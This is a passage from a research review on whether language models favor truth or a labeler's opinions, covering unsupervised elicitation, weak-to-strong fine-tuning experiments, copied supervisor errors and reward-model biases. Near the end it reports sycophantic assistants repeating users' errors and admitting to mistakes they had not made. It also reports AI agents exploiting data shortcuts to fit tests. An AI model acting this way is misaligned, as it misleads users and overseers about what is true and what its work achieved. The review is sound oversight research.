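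Examples with random labels show the format and the kind of question but not which concept the researcher wants, so the concept comes from the model. On TruthfulQA, four such examples raised accuracy by about 13 points. This is fairly direct evidence that when the model is asked whether a claim is true, its default is closer to truth than to the misconceptions TruthfulQA tests.

Correct labels still helped on some tasks. On GSM8K, accuracy with random labels leveled off at about 61%, while correct labels raised it to about 68%. On Alpaca, accuracy with a single randomly labeled example came within one point of accuracy with correctly labeled examples.

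Some of the original gap also came from a formatting error. Wen and colleagues' prompts ended with a space, which Llama usually follows with a number. For example, it might complete "The capital of France is " with a distance in kilometers instead of "Paris". Removing the space improved accuracy, especially with randomly labeled examples. A model can therefore appear not to favor a concept simply because the prompt made the expected answer unlikely.

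The most serious problem concerns TruthfulQA. Wen and colleagues say their consistency rule forbids two different answers to the same question from both being true. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the rule that Wen and colleagues actually used depends on the correct labels, because it requires all the true answers to a question to share one label and all the false answers to share the other.

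This leaks information. For a question about the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host its national government, the false answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. A model that has learned that London hosts the British government can reject London, and the rule then makes it reject Saint Petersburg too, even if it was uncertain about that answer. The rule can also help when no single answer is obvious. If a model is right about each of five answers 70% of the time, and its errors are independent, a majority vote under this rule would label all five correctly 84% of the time.

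The leak can push ICM's training labels toward the correct ones, which makes it less surprising that ICM nearly matched correct labels. But the leak probably doesn't account for the whole result. When Wen and colleagues removed the consistency rule, performance on TruthfulQA was only moderately worse. Shrivastava and colleagues found that each round of bootstrapping without the rule moved accuracy closer to the level reached with correct labels. Both results suggest that truth is more salient than the misconceptions in these models, though by less than the 90.9% figure implies.

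Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce ICM's labeling runs on the two other datasets they tried, even though Wen and colleagues confirmed that the settings were the same. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before ICM had labeled all 256 examples. On the blog posts, accuracy peaked at about 65% and fell to about 60%. Other researchers told Shrivastava's team of similar problems. Wen and colleagues had reported that one coauthor replicated their findings with different code and another base model, so the method may work but be fragile.

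But the conclusion about the blog posts doesn't depend on ICM. Shrivastava and colleagues found that the base model was about 75% accurate with no examples, which is well above the human annotators' accuracy and close to the 78% it reached with many correct labels.

The methods' success also depended on small training sets. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the number of examples from about 2,000 to about 30,000, fine-tuning on correct labels gained around 10 points. The methods without correct labels gained less, and in most cases nothing. The researchers attribute this to long training teaching the model something new instead of only drawing out what it already knows. On Alpaca, where the "correct" labels are people's choices, what the model learns could include those people's habits. That would fit the earlier argument that training on more labels shifts a model from its existing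 concepts toward the labeler's.

### A professor's opinion, punctuation and politics

All of these tests leave open what happens when the prompt offers a strong rival to truth. Canavan and colleagues added rivals on purpose in the first of their three challenges. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a mathematics problem from GSM8K with one correct and one incorrect solution and asked which was more correct. They then added one of three cues, which favored the correct solution only half of the time:

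| Cue | What changed | Loss of accuracy for most methods |
|---|---|---|
| A professor's agreement | The prompt said that a professor had given one solution's answer | More than 10 points |
| Punctuation | One solution had extra periods, question marks and exclamation points | At most 5 points |
| Tense | One solution was in the past or future tense | At most 2 points |

The methods included prompts without examples, prompts with random labels, bootstrapping, unsupervised probes, and a probe trained on easy number comparisons. Of the three cues, only the professor's agreement resembles a supervisor's opinion. It reduced performance more than the other two did, so the drop isn't just a reaction to any added pattern.

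But a model that follows the professor may still be trying to answer truthfully. Suppose it is 70% confident in one solution and expects professors to be right 95% of the time. If the professor supports the other solution, the model should give that solution about an 89% chance of being right. In this experiment the professor was right only half of the time, but nothing in the prompt indicated this. To show that a model prefers someone's opinion to the truth, researchers would have to make it clear to the model that the person is unreliable. The professor's opinion also appears in the prompt, as in the experiments with Alice, while most labelers' opinions do not.

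In the test with political statements, the competing concept was political leaning, which was already in the data. Canavan and colleagues took statements from a fact-checking website and labeled each for factual correctness and for whether it was left-wing. The two properties were uncorrelated. Every method followed political leaning more closely than correctness when the prompt asked about political leaning, and nearly every method still did when the prompt asked about correctness. The exceptions were probes that combined many principal components.

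Political leaning is a property of the statement, not a supervisor's opinion of it. It is often visible in the wording, whereas checking a politician's claim may require facts that an 8-billion-parameter model has never learned. The result shows that prompting a model for factual correctness doesn't guarantee that it will apply that concept, but leaves open whether the model would reproduce a labeler's mistaken belief when it has learned the correct fact.

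Political opinion also took the place of truth on questions with no correct answer. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) used Llama 3.1 70B on a mix of mathematics problems and opposing liberal and conservative claims about policy. A good method would have been uncertain about the political claims, but bootstrapping ended up labeling all the liberal answers as correct. Those labels are coherent and easy to predict from one another, which are also the properties ICM selects for. On questions where a model lacks knowledge, the same process could lead the model to label one group's opinion as true.

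### Asking for the truth and asking for a person's answer

A direct comparison would ask one base model whether each statement in a set is true and, separately, what a particular person would say about it. Researchers could then compare how many examples the model needed for each question. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have done exactly this, but some have measured parts of it.

The closest is by Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), who in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* used ICM to infer what people in a given country or political party would say in opinion surveys. A base model, Llama 3.1 70B, produced the labels. The chat version of the model then used them as examples to predict answers to new questions. Labels from ICM worked as well as the groups' actual majority answers:

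| Whose answers | Examples labeled by ICM | Examples with the actual answers |
|---|---|---|
| People in a given country | 71.7% | 71.2% |
| Democrats, Republicans or Independents | 81.9% | 81.0% |

ICM also came within about a point of correct labels on TruthfulQA. This doesn't show that truth has a special status in the model, because ICM can recover whatever familiar concept the prompt names, including the opinions of a group that people write about a lot. The figures don't show whether truth or a group's opinions are easier to recover, because the questions differ and the survey answers came from a chat model.

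The results for particular groups are more informative about labelers. Examples from ICM improved predictions for Democrats and Republicans but not for Independents, whose views follow no party line. They did not significantly improve predictions for Nigeria or Russia, and they made predictions for Brazil worse. Mahbub and colleagues found that the method works least well for groups that are poorly represented in the pretraining text. A single unknown labeler is an extreme example of such a group.

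The same study suggests that a model more easily imitates a labeler whose labels fit a pattern it recognizes than an equally accurate labeler whose labels don't. Mahbub and colleagues made ICM's labels less consistent with one another without changing their accuracy. Predictions from these examples were about eight points less accurate on both surveys, and for the countries they were no better than predictions without examples. Wen and colleagues had found a similar effect with random errors in labels for truth and mathematics. These results fit the earlier argument that a supervisor's scattered mistakes are less likely than mistakes with a familiar pattern to keep a model from learning truth.

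Other studies, not limited to base models, ask models to predict people's mistakes. One in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a story in which Alice puts a violin in a blue container and leaves. Her sister then moves it to a red container and rearranges all the containers. People assigned a probability of 59–71% to the blue container, where Alice should expect to find the violin. When asked to predict people's answers, GPT-5 gave 80–85%, so it overestimated how well people reason. Another model predicted the place where the violin actually was. Both models had trouble setting aside information they had and modeling an imperfect reasoner.

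Base models may be better at predicting what people say. Kang and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models assign much lower probability to real people's words than to their own output, while base models assign the two about equal probability. A chat model's difficulty in predicting people could therefore come from its later training, but researchers would need to repeat the violin test on base models to find out.

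Errors in reasoning seem especially hard to imitate. *Learning to Make MISTAKEs* (2025) reports that models are much worse at simulating a student's incorrect reasoning than at solving the problem correctly, though fine-tuning on generated examples of mistakes helps. A model may need many more labels to learn a labeler's faulty reasoning than to learn the labeler's belief in myths, because it only has to remember a popular myth but must apply a faulty rule to new numbers to reproduce a student's wrong answer.

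## Fine-tuning experiments with labels from weaker models

Prompting and self-labeling show which concept a base model applies when nobody supplies correct labels. Fine-tuning on a supervisor's labels also gives the model evidence about the supervisor's habits. Researchers have mostly tested this with small language models as supervisors and larger ones as students. The students usually become more accurate than their supervisors but still copy many of the supervisors' errors. Because people agree on the correct answer in most of the tasks, the experiments compare an accepted answer with a small model's mistakes and provide little evidence about truth versus human opinion.

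### The 2023 experiment

Burns and colleagues introduced this design in December 2023. They wanted to know what will happen when people supervise models that know more than they do, so they put a small model in the person's place. Each test had three steps:

1. They fine-tuned a small base model on correct labels to create the supervisor.
2. The supervisor labeled new examples, and they fine-tuned a larger base model, the student, on those labels.
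3. They fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on correct labels to find the ceiling.

All the language models belonged to the GPT-4 family, so they shared its general architecture and pretraining data. Their pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. The weakest supervisors performed at about the level of GPT-2, and the strongest student was the GPT-4 base model.

| Task | What counts as correct | PGR from plain fine-tuning | Effect of a larger student |
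|---|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions | The dataset's answer | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | PGR rises |
| Chess puzzles | The best first move | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% for some small gaps | PGR falls |
| Comparing two ChatGPT replies | The reply a human labeler preferred | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Little improvement |

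On the ChatGPT replies, a student that closed the whole gap would predict people's preferences as well as one trained on them directly. The low PGR there shows that a small model's guesses about what people prefer did little to bring out the larger model's better guesses. It is not evidence against the salience of truth, because the task was to predict preferences. Several of the language datasets, such as those on ethics and sentiment, also depend on human judgment.

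Chess comes closest to a test of truth, because the best move doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The pretraining data contained moves by fairly strong players, which were not always the best ones. But in chess, larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap. Some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same base model without fine-tuning, so training on the labels had moved them away from better answers they could already give.

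### Counting copied errors

PGR doesn't show how many of the supervisor's errors a student repeats. Burns and colleagues therefore also measured agreement, which is the share of test questions on which the student and the supervisor give the same answer. Suppose the supervisor is right on 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions and the student agrees with it on 85. They can agree on a correct answer at most 70 times, so at least 15 of their agreements are shared errors. If we also know the student's accuracy, we can calculate the exact number:

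Shared errors = (supervisor's errors + agreements − student's correct answers) / 2

A student with 75 correct answers shares (30 + 85 − 75)/2, or 20, of the supervisor's 30 errors. It corrects the other 10 and adds 5 of its own. The formula implies that a student whose accuracy is higher than its agreement with the supervisor repeats fewer than half of the supervisor's errors.

After plain fine-tuning, the students' agreement with their supervisors was high on all three kinds of task. It was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so the students were repeating the supervisor's errors. Larger students repeated fewer errors than smaller ones, which surprised Burns and colleagues because the larger students had more capacity to learn the errors and the training rewarded learning them.

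We would expect this trend if the correct answer is more salient in larger models, but part of it would appear even if it isn't. Suppose that, on the questions the supervisor gets wrong, a small model trained on correct labels is right 60% of the time and a large one 90%. Suppose also that, as students, both copy the supervisor on half of these questions and are right on the rest at those same rates. The small student then repeats 70% of the supervisor's errors and the large one only 55%, although they copy equally often. A better measure would count only the errors that a model of the same size avoids when trained on correct labels.

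A student can also agree less with its supervisor without giving more correct answers. A chess position has many wrong moves, so a student can avoid the supervisor's wrong move and choose another. Larger students agreed less with their supervisors on chess too, even as their PGR fell.

The earlier bits-per-label calculation suggests why a small model's errors are hard to learn. If a supervisor that is right 70% of the time labels 13,000 questions, a student that could predict every error would save 0.881 bits per label, or about 11,500 bits in total. By that measure, truth remains the favored concept only if describing the supervisor's habits takes more than 11,500 bits. A description that long is plausible for a small language model, whose mistakes depend on millions of weights, but much less plausible for a person with familiar misconceptions.

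Students also picked up more of the supervisor's errors as training went on. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell, sometimes during the first pass through the training examples. Stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR over training to the end by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks and about 5 on the ChatGPT replies. Finding that moment requires correct labels, so this isn't a usable method, but the pattern fits the prediction that more labels shift a model from the truth toward the labeler's judgments.

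### Letting the student disagree

Burns and colleagues reduced copying by adding a term to the training loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers. In effect, the student's target becomes a mixture:

Target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's current answer, rounded to 0 or 1

For the largest students, α, the weight on the student's own prediction (rounded to 0 or 1), rose gradually to 0.75. Suppose the supervisor gives a statement a 70% chance of being true and the student leans toward false. The target is then 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0, or 17.5%, so training strengthens the student's disagreement. If the student leans toward true, the target is 92.5%.

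With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this method raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly because the student copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. In a few cases, the student agreed with the correct answers more often than with the supervisor, whose labels it had trained on. When the student was not much larger than the supervisor, the method made little difference or slightly hurt performance. It also used the fact that half of the correct answers were "yes", which a trainer with only fallible labels would not know for certain.

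This result is good evidence that the largest students leaned strongly toward answers of their own and that those answers were usually correct. But the added term would strengthen a student's first answer whether it was true or a popular misconception.

### Tests of salience

Burns and colleagues suspected that students beat their supervisors when the correct concept is already salient to the student. They found that prompting the largest models with five correct examples worked about as well as fine-tuning. When the weak supervisor labeled the five examples instead, accuracy fell, but it fell less with better supervisors. For the largest students, prompting with the supervisor's labels still matched or beat plain fine-tuning on those labels, though fine-tuning with the confidence term was generally better than prompting.

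A model can learn almost nothing about a supervisor's habits from five labels, so any errors among them act mostly as noise. A supervisor that is right 70% of the time has an 83% chance of making at least one error in five labels. The largest models still did fairly well, which suggests that they needed little help to identify the task. Burns and colleagues trust this prompting test less than fine-tuning because prompting encourages a model to continue human text, while fine-tuning encourages it to output its knowledge.

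Burns and colleagues also tried to make the task more salient without using preference labels. They first trained students to predict the text of ChatGPT conversations, including the replies that people had ranked worst, and then trained them on the supervisor's comparisons of replies. PGR rose by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even when measured against a ceiling model with the same extra training. Combined with stopping training at the best moment, the method brought PGR to about 30–40%.

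Additional training on relevant text therefore helped the students avoid copying the supervisor's errors, much as training on Amazon reviews had produced a sentiment neuron. It presumably made the quality of a reply, as people judge it, more salient. Some of the replies came from people or stronger models, so the text may also have given the students some indication of what a good reply looks like.

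The last test was the linear-probe comparison described earlier. Probes trained on correct labels reached 72% on the base model and 78% after fine-tuning on weak labels, while fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels reached 82%. Fine-tuning on the faulty labels had therefore made the correct answers easier to extract from the activations, closing 60% of the gap between probing the base model and fine-tuning on correct labels. The probe was also noticeably more accurate than the student's own answers, and students were generally more accurate than their supervisors. The activations must therefore have contained information about the correct answer that the student wasn't using, and not just the supervisor's verdict, which the student had learned and which is usually right. Mallen and colleagues' quirky models similarly represented the truth while giving Bob's answers.

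It is less clear that the weak labels made truth more salient than the supervisor's judgment. Burns and colleagues didn't train a probe to predict the supervisor's errors, which may also have become easier to read. They also probed only the last layer, which in a base model serves mainly to predict the next word. Fine-tuning may only have moved the answer there from earlier layers, where a probe could have found it in the base model.

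### Students that had never read any text

One objection to the language results is that the students' pretraining data probably included people answering similar questions. To avoid this problem, Burns and colleagues ran a version with images. The supervisor was AlexNet, an early image classifier. The students were linear classifiers on top of two DINO models, which had been trained on unlabeled images. AlexNet labeled 40,000 photographs from ImageNet, and the researchers tested the students on 10,000 others.

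| Student | Supervisor's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 58% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 42% |

The DINO models were not trained on human text, so neither knowledge of labelers learned from text nor earlier exposure to people's answers can explain these results. Pretraining on images must have produced features that match object categories more closely than AlexNet's labels do. The natural abstraction hypothesis would predict this for visible things such as trees.

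The result doesn't carry over easily to a language model with a human supervisor, because DINO, unlike a language model, had no ready-made concept of what a labeler would say, so the concept of truth had little competition. Also, the "correct" answer in ImageNet is the category that people assigned to a photograph, which for most objects is the true one.

### Other ways to beat a supervisor

A student can outperform its supervisor without having a concept of truth. Moniri and Hassani (2025) proved in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that, in simple models, a student can do so just by fitting the data more smoothly. If the supervisor has fitted random quirks of its own training data, a student with a stronger penalty on complicated solutions will smooth some of them away. They also describe a case closer to the salience account, in which the student learns easy features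 from its supervisor and draws on pretraining for harder ones. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) examines whether the student needs any structural advantage, using a supervisor and a student that solve the same kind of linear regression.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show exactly which errors a simple student inherits. Their main case is a linear student that can represent only certain patterns. Its average squared error is

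Student's error = part of the truth it can't represent + part of the supervisor's error it can represent

Li and Cai give an example in which the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. This could happen, for instance, if the part of the truth that the student can't represent adds 2 to its error, and the supervisor's error has two components, of sizes 4 and 1, only one of which the student can represent and therefore copies. The student's total error is then 3, lower than the supervisor's, if it copies the small component, and 6 if it copies the large one.

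This gives a different reading of the 2023 results. A small model's mistakes may fail to transfer to a large model simply because they follow patterns that the large model's features don't capture. Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, reach a similar conclusion for more general models. They show that a student can memorize wrong labels and still not repeat the errors on new questions, provided the errors don't line up with its main features. A measure based on this idea predicted trends in student performance in tests with 52 language models, without needing correct labels.

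This account also implies that popular errors, such as the lightning myth, are the most dangerous, because they correspond to features that a base model already has. By contrast, a student model could memorize the label about the Danube without becoming worse at geography.

### Does pretraining supply the concept?

If salience explains the students' success, models with little pretraining should fail. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 154 saved checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. The supervisors were versions of the same models with about a billion parameters, and the tasks were to judge which replies were more helpful or more harmless. Early checkpoints, such as the first 15 of Pythia, did poorly. Performance rose at later checkpoints, passed the supervisor's and then leveled off.

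Students tended to do better on checkpoints from which a linear probe could read the concept well. In one setting, the probe's performance explained about 90% of the variation in the students' performance, and it was a better predictor than the model's general skill at predicting text. This is weaker support for salience than it may seem, because the students in Yao and colleagues' experiments were themselves linear classifiers on frozen activations. The probe and the student differed mainly in whose labels they learned from, so a close correlation between them is not surprising.

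Their theory gives another reason to expect a limit. In a simplified model, pretraining places the student near the right concept, and the labels then move it closer until the supervisor's systematic bias stops it. Simulated students that started close enough soon did better than the supervisor, but with much longer training their error slowly rose back toward the supervisor's. A student that starts at random in this model fails even with correct labels. The theory applies to concepts too difficult to learn from scratch, so it doesn't conflict with the simpler cases where a student succeeds without pretraining.

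### Replications with open models

EleutherAI repeated the language experiments with Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student. PGR was positive on all 21 datasets where there was room for improvement. The confidence term helped on 16 of them, but the difference could have been due to chance. EleutherAI notes that this is consistent with the 2023 results, in which the term did little for models of this size.

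In another experiment, EleutherAI used the trained student to relabel its own training data, then trained a fresh copy on the new labels. They reasoned that repeating this many times would lead to the concept most salient to the model, even if it was unrelated to the task. Two rounds brought no consistent improvement. If truth were by far the most salient concept, some improvement would be likely, although two rounds may be too few to show it.

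Probes trained on the supervisor's labels, including ones designed to favor the most prominent patterns in the activations, also did poorly on many datasets. EleutherAI suggests that plain fine-tuning may already draw out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. In that case, the remaining gap between the student and the ceiling model would come from what correct labels teach the ceiling model, rather than from knowledge the student failed to use.

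Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring how often students copy errors they could have avoided, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They trained 12 pairs of open models on 15 of the language tasks, using the confidence term, and sorted the test questions by whether the supervisor and the ceiling model were right. Where only the ceiling model was right, students answered 71.9% of the questions correctly. On the other 28.1%, the students repeated errors that correct labels would have taught them to avoid.

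Where the supervisor was right and the ceiling model was wrong, students were correct 42.2% of the time. Goel and colleagues conclude that students also learn things from the supervisor that they would not learn from correct labels, so they don't beat the supervisor through existing knowledge alone. The figure probably overstates this effect. When the larger model is unsure about a yes-or-no question, a second ceiling model with a different random start would also sometimes be right where the first was wrong.

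Results from a newer pair of models show how much the training method matters. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat to supervise Qwen3-4B-Base on choosing the better of two chat replies. They spent a week tuning four existing methods by hand, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then searched for better methods and reached 0.97 in five days.

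Several of their methods use the student to decide which labels to trust. One trained a CCS probe on the student, gave more weight to examples where the probe and the supervisor agreed, and reached a PGR of 0.93. The supervisor's labels also show which of the probe's two groups contains the true statements, as long as more than half of the labels are right.

Another method, with a PGR of 0.78, estimated how often the supervisor errs on different kinds of examples and combined these error rates with the base model's predictions. Suppose the base model gives reply A an 80% chance of being better, but a supervisor that is right 70% of the time prefers B. The combined probability for A is (0.8 × 0.3)/(0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), or 63%, so the new label favors A. Modeling the supervisor's errors thus helps to recover the correct answer rather than to imitate the supervisor.

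These results suggest that the student already had the better concept and that plain fine-tuning often failed to select it. But the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and some exploited shortcuts in the data, so part of the improvement may come from fitting the tests. In Wen and colleagues' test on Claude Sonnet 4, the method based on the supervisor's error rates produced a gain of half a point, which was within the noise.

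### Larger and newer students

No later study seems to have repeated the measurement behind the 2023 size trend, so it is uncertain whether larger and newer students still copy fewer errors. EleutherAI tested only one pair of models. Goel and colleagues used only students with 7 to 9 billion parameters and report no trend with size. Yao and colleagues varied the amount of pretraining but not the size of the student, and measured accuracy instead of copied errors.

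However, *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports significant overfitting to wrong labels in three series of models on mathematics problems, and attributes it to strong models' ability to fit whatever labels they receive. Discarding suspect labels was not enough, because it also lowered the quality of the remaining questions and left students weaker on hard ones. A method that improved both the questions and the labels increased PGR, to as much as 100% for some models.

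Goel and colleagues' other findings suggest that the choice of supervisor may matter as much as the student's size. Students gained more when their errors overlapped less with the supervisor's, even after allowing for the difference in accuracy. Across 130 models, the mistakes of more capable models were also more alike. A base model that has absorbed popular misconceptions shares many errors with a human labeler, so it may gain less from its own judgment than the students in these experiments did.

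## Fine-tuning experiments in which the labeler is easy to predict

The supervisors in the weak-to-strong experiments were small language models, which the students had not learned to predict in pretraining. Burns and colleagues expect future models to be very good at predicting people, so a model with a human supervisor might give the supervisor's human-level answers instead of its own better ones. When they made the supervisor easy to predict, most of the student's advantage disappeared. But they did this with artificial shortcuts, and it is uncertain whether a concept of the labeler learned in pretraining would have the same effect.

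### Errors the student can reproduce exactly

Burns and colleagues first tested a case in which the student could copy its supervisor perfectly. They ran SciQ, a set of science questions, through a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family and recorded its activations. Each supervisor was a linear probe that could read only the first 10, 30, 100, 300 or 1,000 numbers in those activations. The student was a probe that could read all of them, so it could match any supervisor by giving the extra numbers no weight. The supervisors learned from 10,000 correctly labeled questions and then labeled another 13,000 for the student.

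The students hardly improved on their supervisors, whose accuracy ranged from about 58% to 85%. They also agreed with the supervisors far more often than the supervisors were right, so the students had learned many of their errors.

The researchers then made labels with the same accuracy but random errors by flipping correct answers at random. Students trained on these became much more accurate than their labels. In a third test, the researchers added random errors to the labels of the supervisor that read 300 numbers, which was right about 80% of the time. The student roughly matched the supervisor's accuracy because it filtered out the random errors but kept the predictable ones.

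The third test shows how PGR could mislead when people supply the labels. If a labeler's considered opinions are right 80% of the time but random slips reverse a tenth of the verdicts, the labels are about 74% accurate. A student that reproduced the considered opinions would reach 80% and seem to have outperformed its supervisor, although it had corrected none of the labeler's false beliefs, only the slips.

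The bits-per-label calculation gives the same result. A student that can predict every error of an 80%-accurate supervisor saves about 0.72 bits per label, or roughly 9,300 bits over 13,000 labels. Describing the supervisor's 300 weights at ten bits each would take only 3,000 bits.

### Equal accuracy, different errors

Burns and colleagues next fine-tuned whole models on labels with various kinds of error. They started from correct labels and flipped just enough of them to match a weak model's error rate:

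| Labels they flipped | What would help a student predict the errors |
|---|---|
| Random ones | Nothing |
| Those for the longest prompts | The length of the prompt |
| Those for the shortest prompts | The length of the prompt |
| Those the ceiling model was least sure about | How hard the question is |
| Those the ceiling model got right most confidently | How obvious the answer is |

PGR varied greatly among these sets, although their accuracy was identical. Students learned to copy errors on the longest prompts much faster than they learned to copy a real weak model's errors. When the errors were random, students often kept improving throughout training.

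The last two rows are the most relevant to human labelers. A person who gets hard questions wrong resembles the case in the fourth row, and a person who believes a myth that the model can easily reject resembles the case in the fifth. The resemblance is loose because a person's misconceptions don't cover every obvious question. Burns and colleagues caution that it is trivial to choose errors that lead to good results, such as random ones, and that the errors that matter are the ones people make.

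### Writing the label into the prompt

In the most extreme test, the researchers ended every prompt with the weak model's label, written as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" or "I think this is incorrect. What do you think?" The student could then match the label by repeating one word.

| Training method | Average PGR on the original tasks | Average PGR with the weak label in the prompt |
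|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | About 0.2 | 0.002 |
| With the confidence term | About 0.8 | 0.046 |

The confidence term still helped on several tasks, but the uncertainty on its average was 0.108, so the average gain could easily be zero. A likely reason for the failure is that the term takes effect gradually, while a student can quickly learn to repeat a word. By the time the term has much influence, the student may already be giving the supervisor's answer, which the term then strengthens.

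This test shows that a student will follow its supervisor almost completely if doing so is easy enough. It is weaker evidence about a student that has to work out the supervisor's opinion. Repeating the supervisor's label requires no knowledge of the supervisor, and it reproduces random errors as easily as systematic ones. A model that knew the supervisor well could predict systematic errors, such as a belief in the lightning myth, but not random ones, such as a slip of the pen. The weak label was also in the prompt during testing, so the results don't show what the student would have answered without it.

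### Why a student might be unable to copy

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) helps to explain these results. Its theory is that a student outperforms its teacher when the student is "unable to fit the mistakes of the weak teacher without incurring additional error".

In their example, the teacher is a pair of rules that label a document positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A student that only counts words can reproduce the rules perfectly by putting all its weight on those two words, and then it learns nothing about other documents. A student that works from numerical summaries of each document's meaning does better than the rules and can also judge documents that contain neither word.

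Their general condition, called expansion, concerns neighbors, such as paraphrases, which the student tends to treat alike. Among examples with the same true answer, let B be those with wrong labels and A those with correct ones. For every sufficiently large group U of examples in B, expansion requires that

share of A that neighbors U > c × share of B that belongs to U

Suppose that 10% of labels are wrong, c is 0.5, and a student copies 40% of the errors. The copied errors make up 4% of all examples, but their neighbors include more than 20% of the correctly labeled examples, or over 18% of all examples. A student that always treated neighbors alike could copy those errors only by getting these correctly labeled neighbors wrong too. Lang and colleagues prove their results for a more realistic student, which treats neighbors alike on average, and they report limited evidence that the condition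 holds on real data.

A firm false belief is much less likely to meet this condition. A labeler who believes the lightning myth will also mislabel its paraphrases, so the examples most similar to the error will be wrong too. Which examples count as similar also depends on the student. A base model that already groups common misconceptions together could learn to endorse all of them without changing its answers about anything else.

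Other theoretical work reaches compatible conclusions. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, the student's improvement is at least as large as its disagreement with the teacher. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyzes small networks and finds that, when data is plentiful, students correct the teacher's labels early in training but may get worse later.

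In Lang and colleagues' explanation, the student succeeds because none of its hypotheses fits the labels. This is strange from a Bayesian point of view, since Bayesian learning usually works best when one of the learner's hypotheses fits the data well. The student is like a reader who considers only grammatical sentences and so reads past the typos in a textbook. A stronger student can consider more hypotheses, and with enough labels it should eventually find one that matches the teacher, errors included. It may have to be much stronger than the teacher to do this, because emulating a system can take far more computing power than the system itself has.

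One proposed alternative is to treat the labels as soft evidence. An ordinary Bayesian update on a label rules out everything inconsistent with it, while a soft update only shifts the odds, for example by doubling them. Doubling the odds for every label would only delay the copying, so the proposal also limits the labels' total influence by making each new one count for less.

In the earlier example, truth had a head start of 100 bits and the labeler's judgment gained 0.469 bits per label. If each label counted for 1% less than the one before, even an endless supply of labels would count for only as much as 100 full labels, so the labeler's judgment would gain at most 47 bits and never catch up. But if the labeler were easy to predict and truth's head start were only 10 bits, the labeler's judgment would catch up after 24 labels. The trainer would therefore need a rough estimate of the head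 start to choose a safe limit. The proposal also gives no particular reason to expect superhuman answers or good performance on new kinds of question.

### Reward models that favor familiar text

A model can learn to favor human-like answers even when the labels are almost all correct. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) studied reward models, which score replies so that developers can train other models on the scores. For each of 69 pairs of training and test sets, they fine-tuned LLaMA-30B to choose which of two replies better followed an instruction, then tested it on instructions of a different kind.

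In one of the better results, a model trained on Python programming judged answers about US history with 84% accuracy. But other test sets included a reply that might tempt a person but that the instruction ruled out. In a simplified example, the instruction is to name an animal that barks but not to reply in capital letters, "even though if you did you would receive $100". Models trained on ordinary instructions often preferred the forbidden reply. They also favored common misconceptions and typical human reasoning errors.

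Clymer and colleagues compared the reward model with a simple rule of picking the reply whose text the model had rated more probable before fine-tuning. The reward model agreed with this rule on 70% of test examples, but picked the reply that followed the instruction on only 66%. Models trained directly on the test tasks did very well on most of them, so lack of ability doesn't explain the reward model's low accuracy.

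The reward model might have learned the rule as a shortcut, because the more probable reply was usually the better one in training. In that case, it should have followed the rule more closely after training on sets where the rule worked well, but the correlation between the two was only 0.2. Clymer and colleagues suggest instead, on evidence they call weak, that traits common in pretraining text, such as helpfulness or agreeableness, are more salient.

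Worryingly, as models grew from 3 to 30 billion parameters, their mistakes overlapped more with those of the simple rule. Larger models here stayed closer to the kind of text people write, whereas larger students in the weak-to-strong experiments copied fewer of a small model's errors. We would expect this difference if models avoid unfamiliar errors more easily than human ones. But the models span only one order of magnitude in size and date from 2023.

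The experiment concerns people in general, not the person who supplied the labels. As with Christiano and colleagues' two reporters, the correct labels fit more than one concept, and the reward model often learned a human-like one. Clymer and colleagues also note that a model could do well on all of their tasks by imitating human judgment, so even perfect scores would not have shown that it could go beyond it.

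Some reward-model errors do not look like imitation of people. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open model, often wrongly favored replies with redundant spacing or made-up content.

### Training on flawed answers

Real human labels contain errors that a model could learn to predict. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* analyzed people's choices between replies in Anthropic's helpfulness data and found that whether a reply matched the user's beliefs and biases was highly predictive of which reply people preferred. Assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also repeated users' errors and admitted to mistakes they hadn't made. A model could learn this habit from such data without any concept of the labelers, because the rule "agree with the user" predicts many of the labelers' choices.

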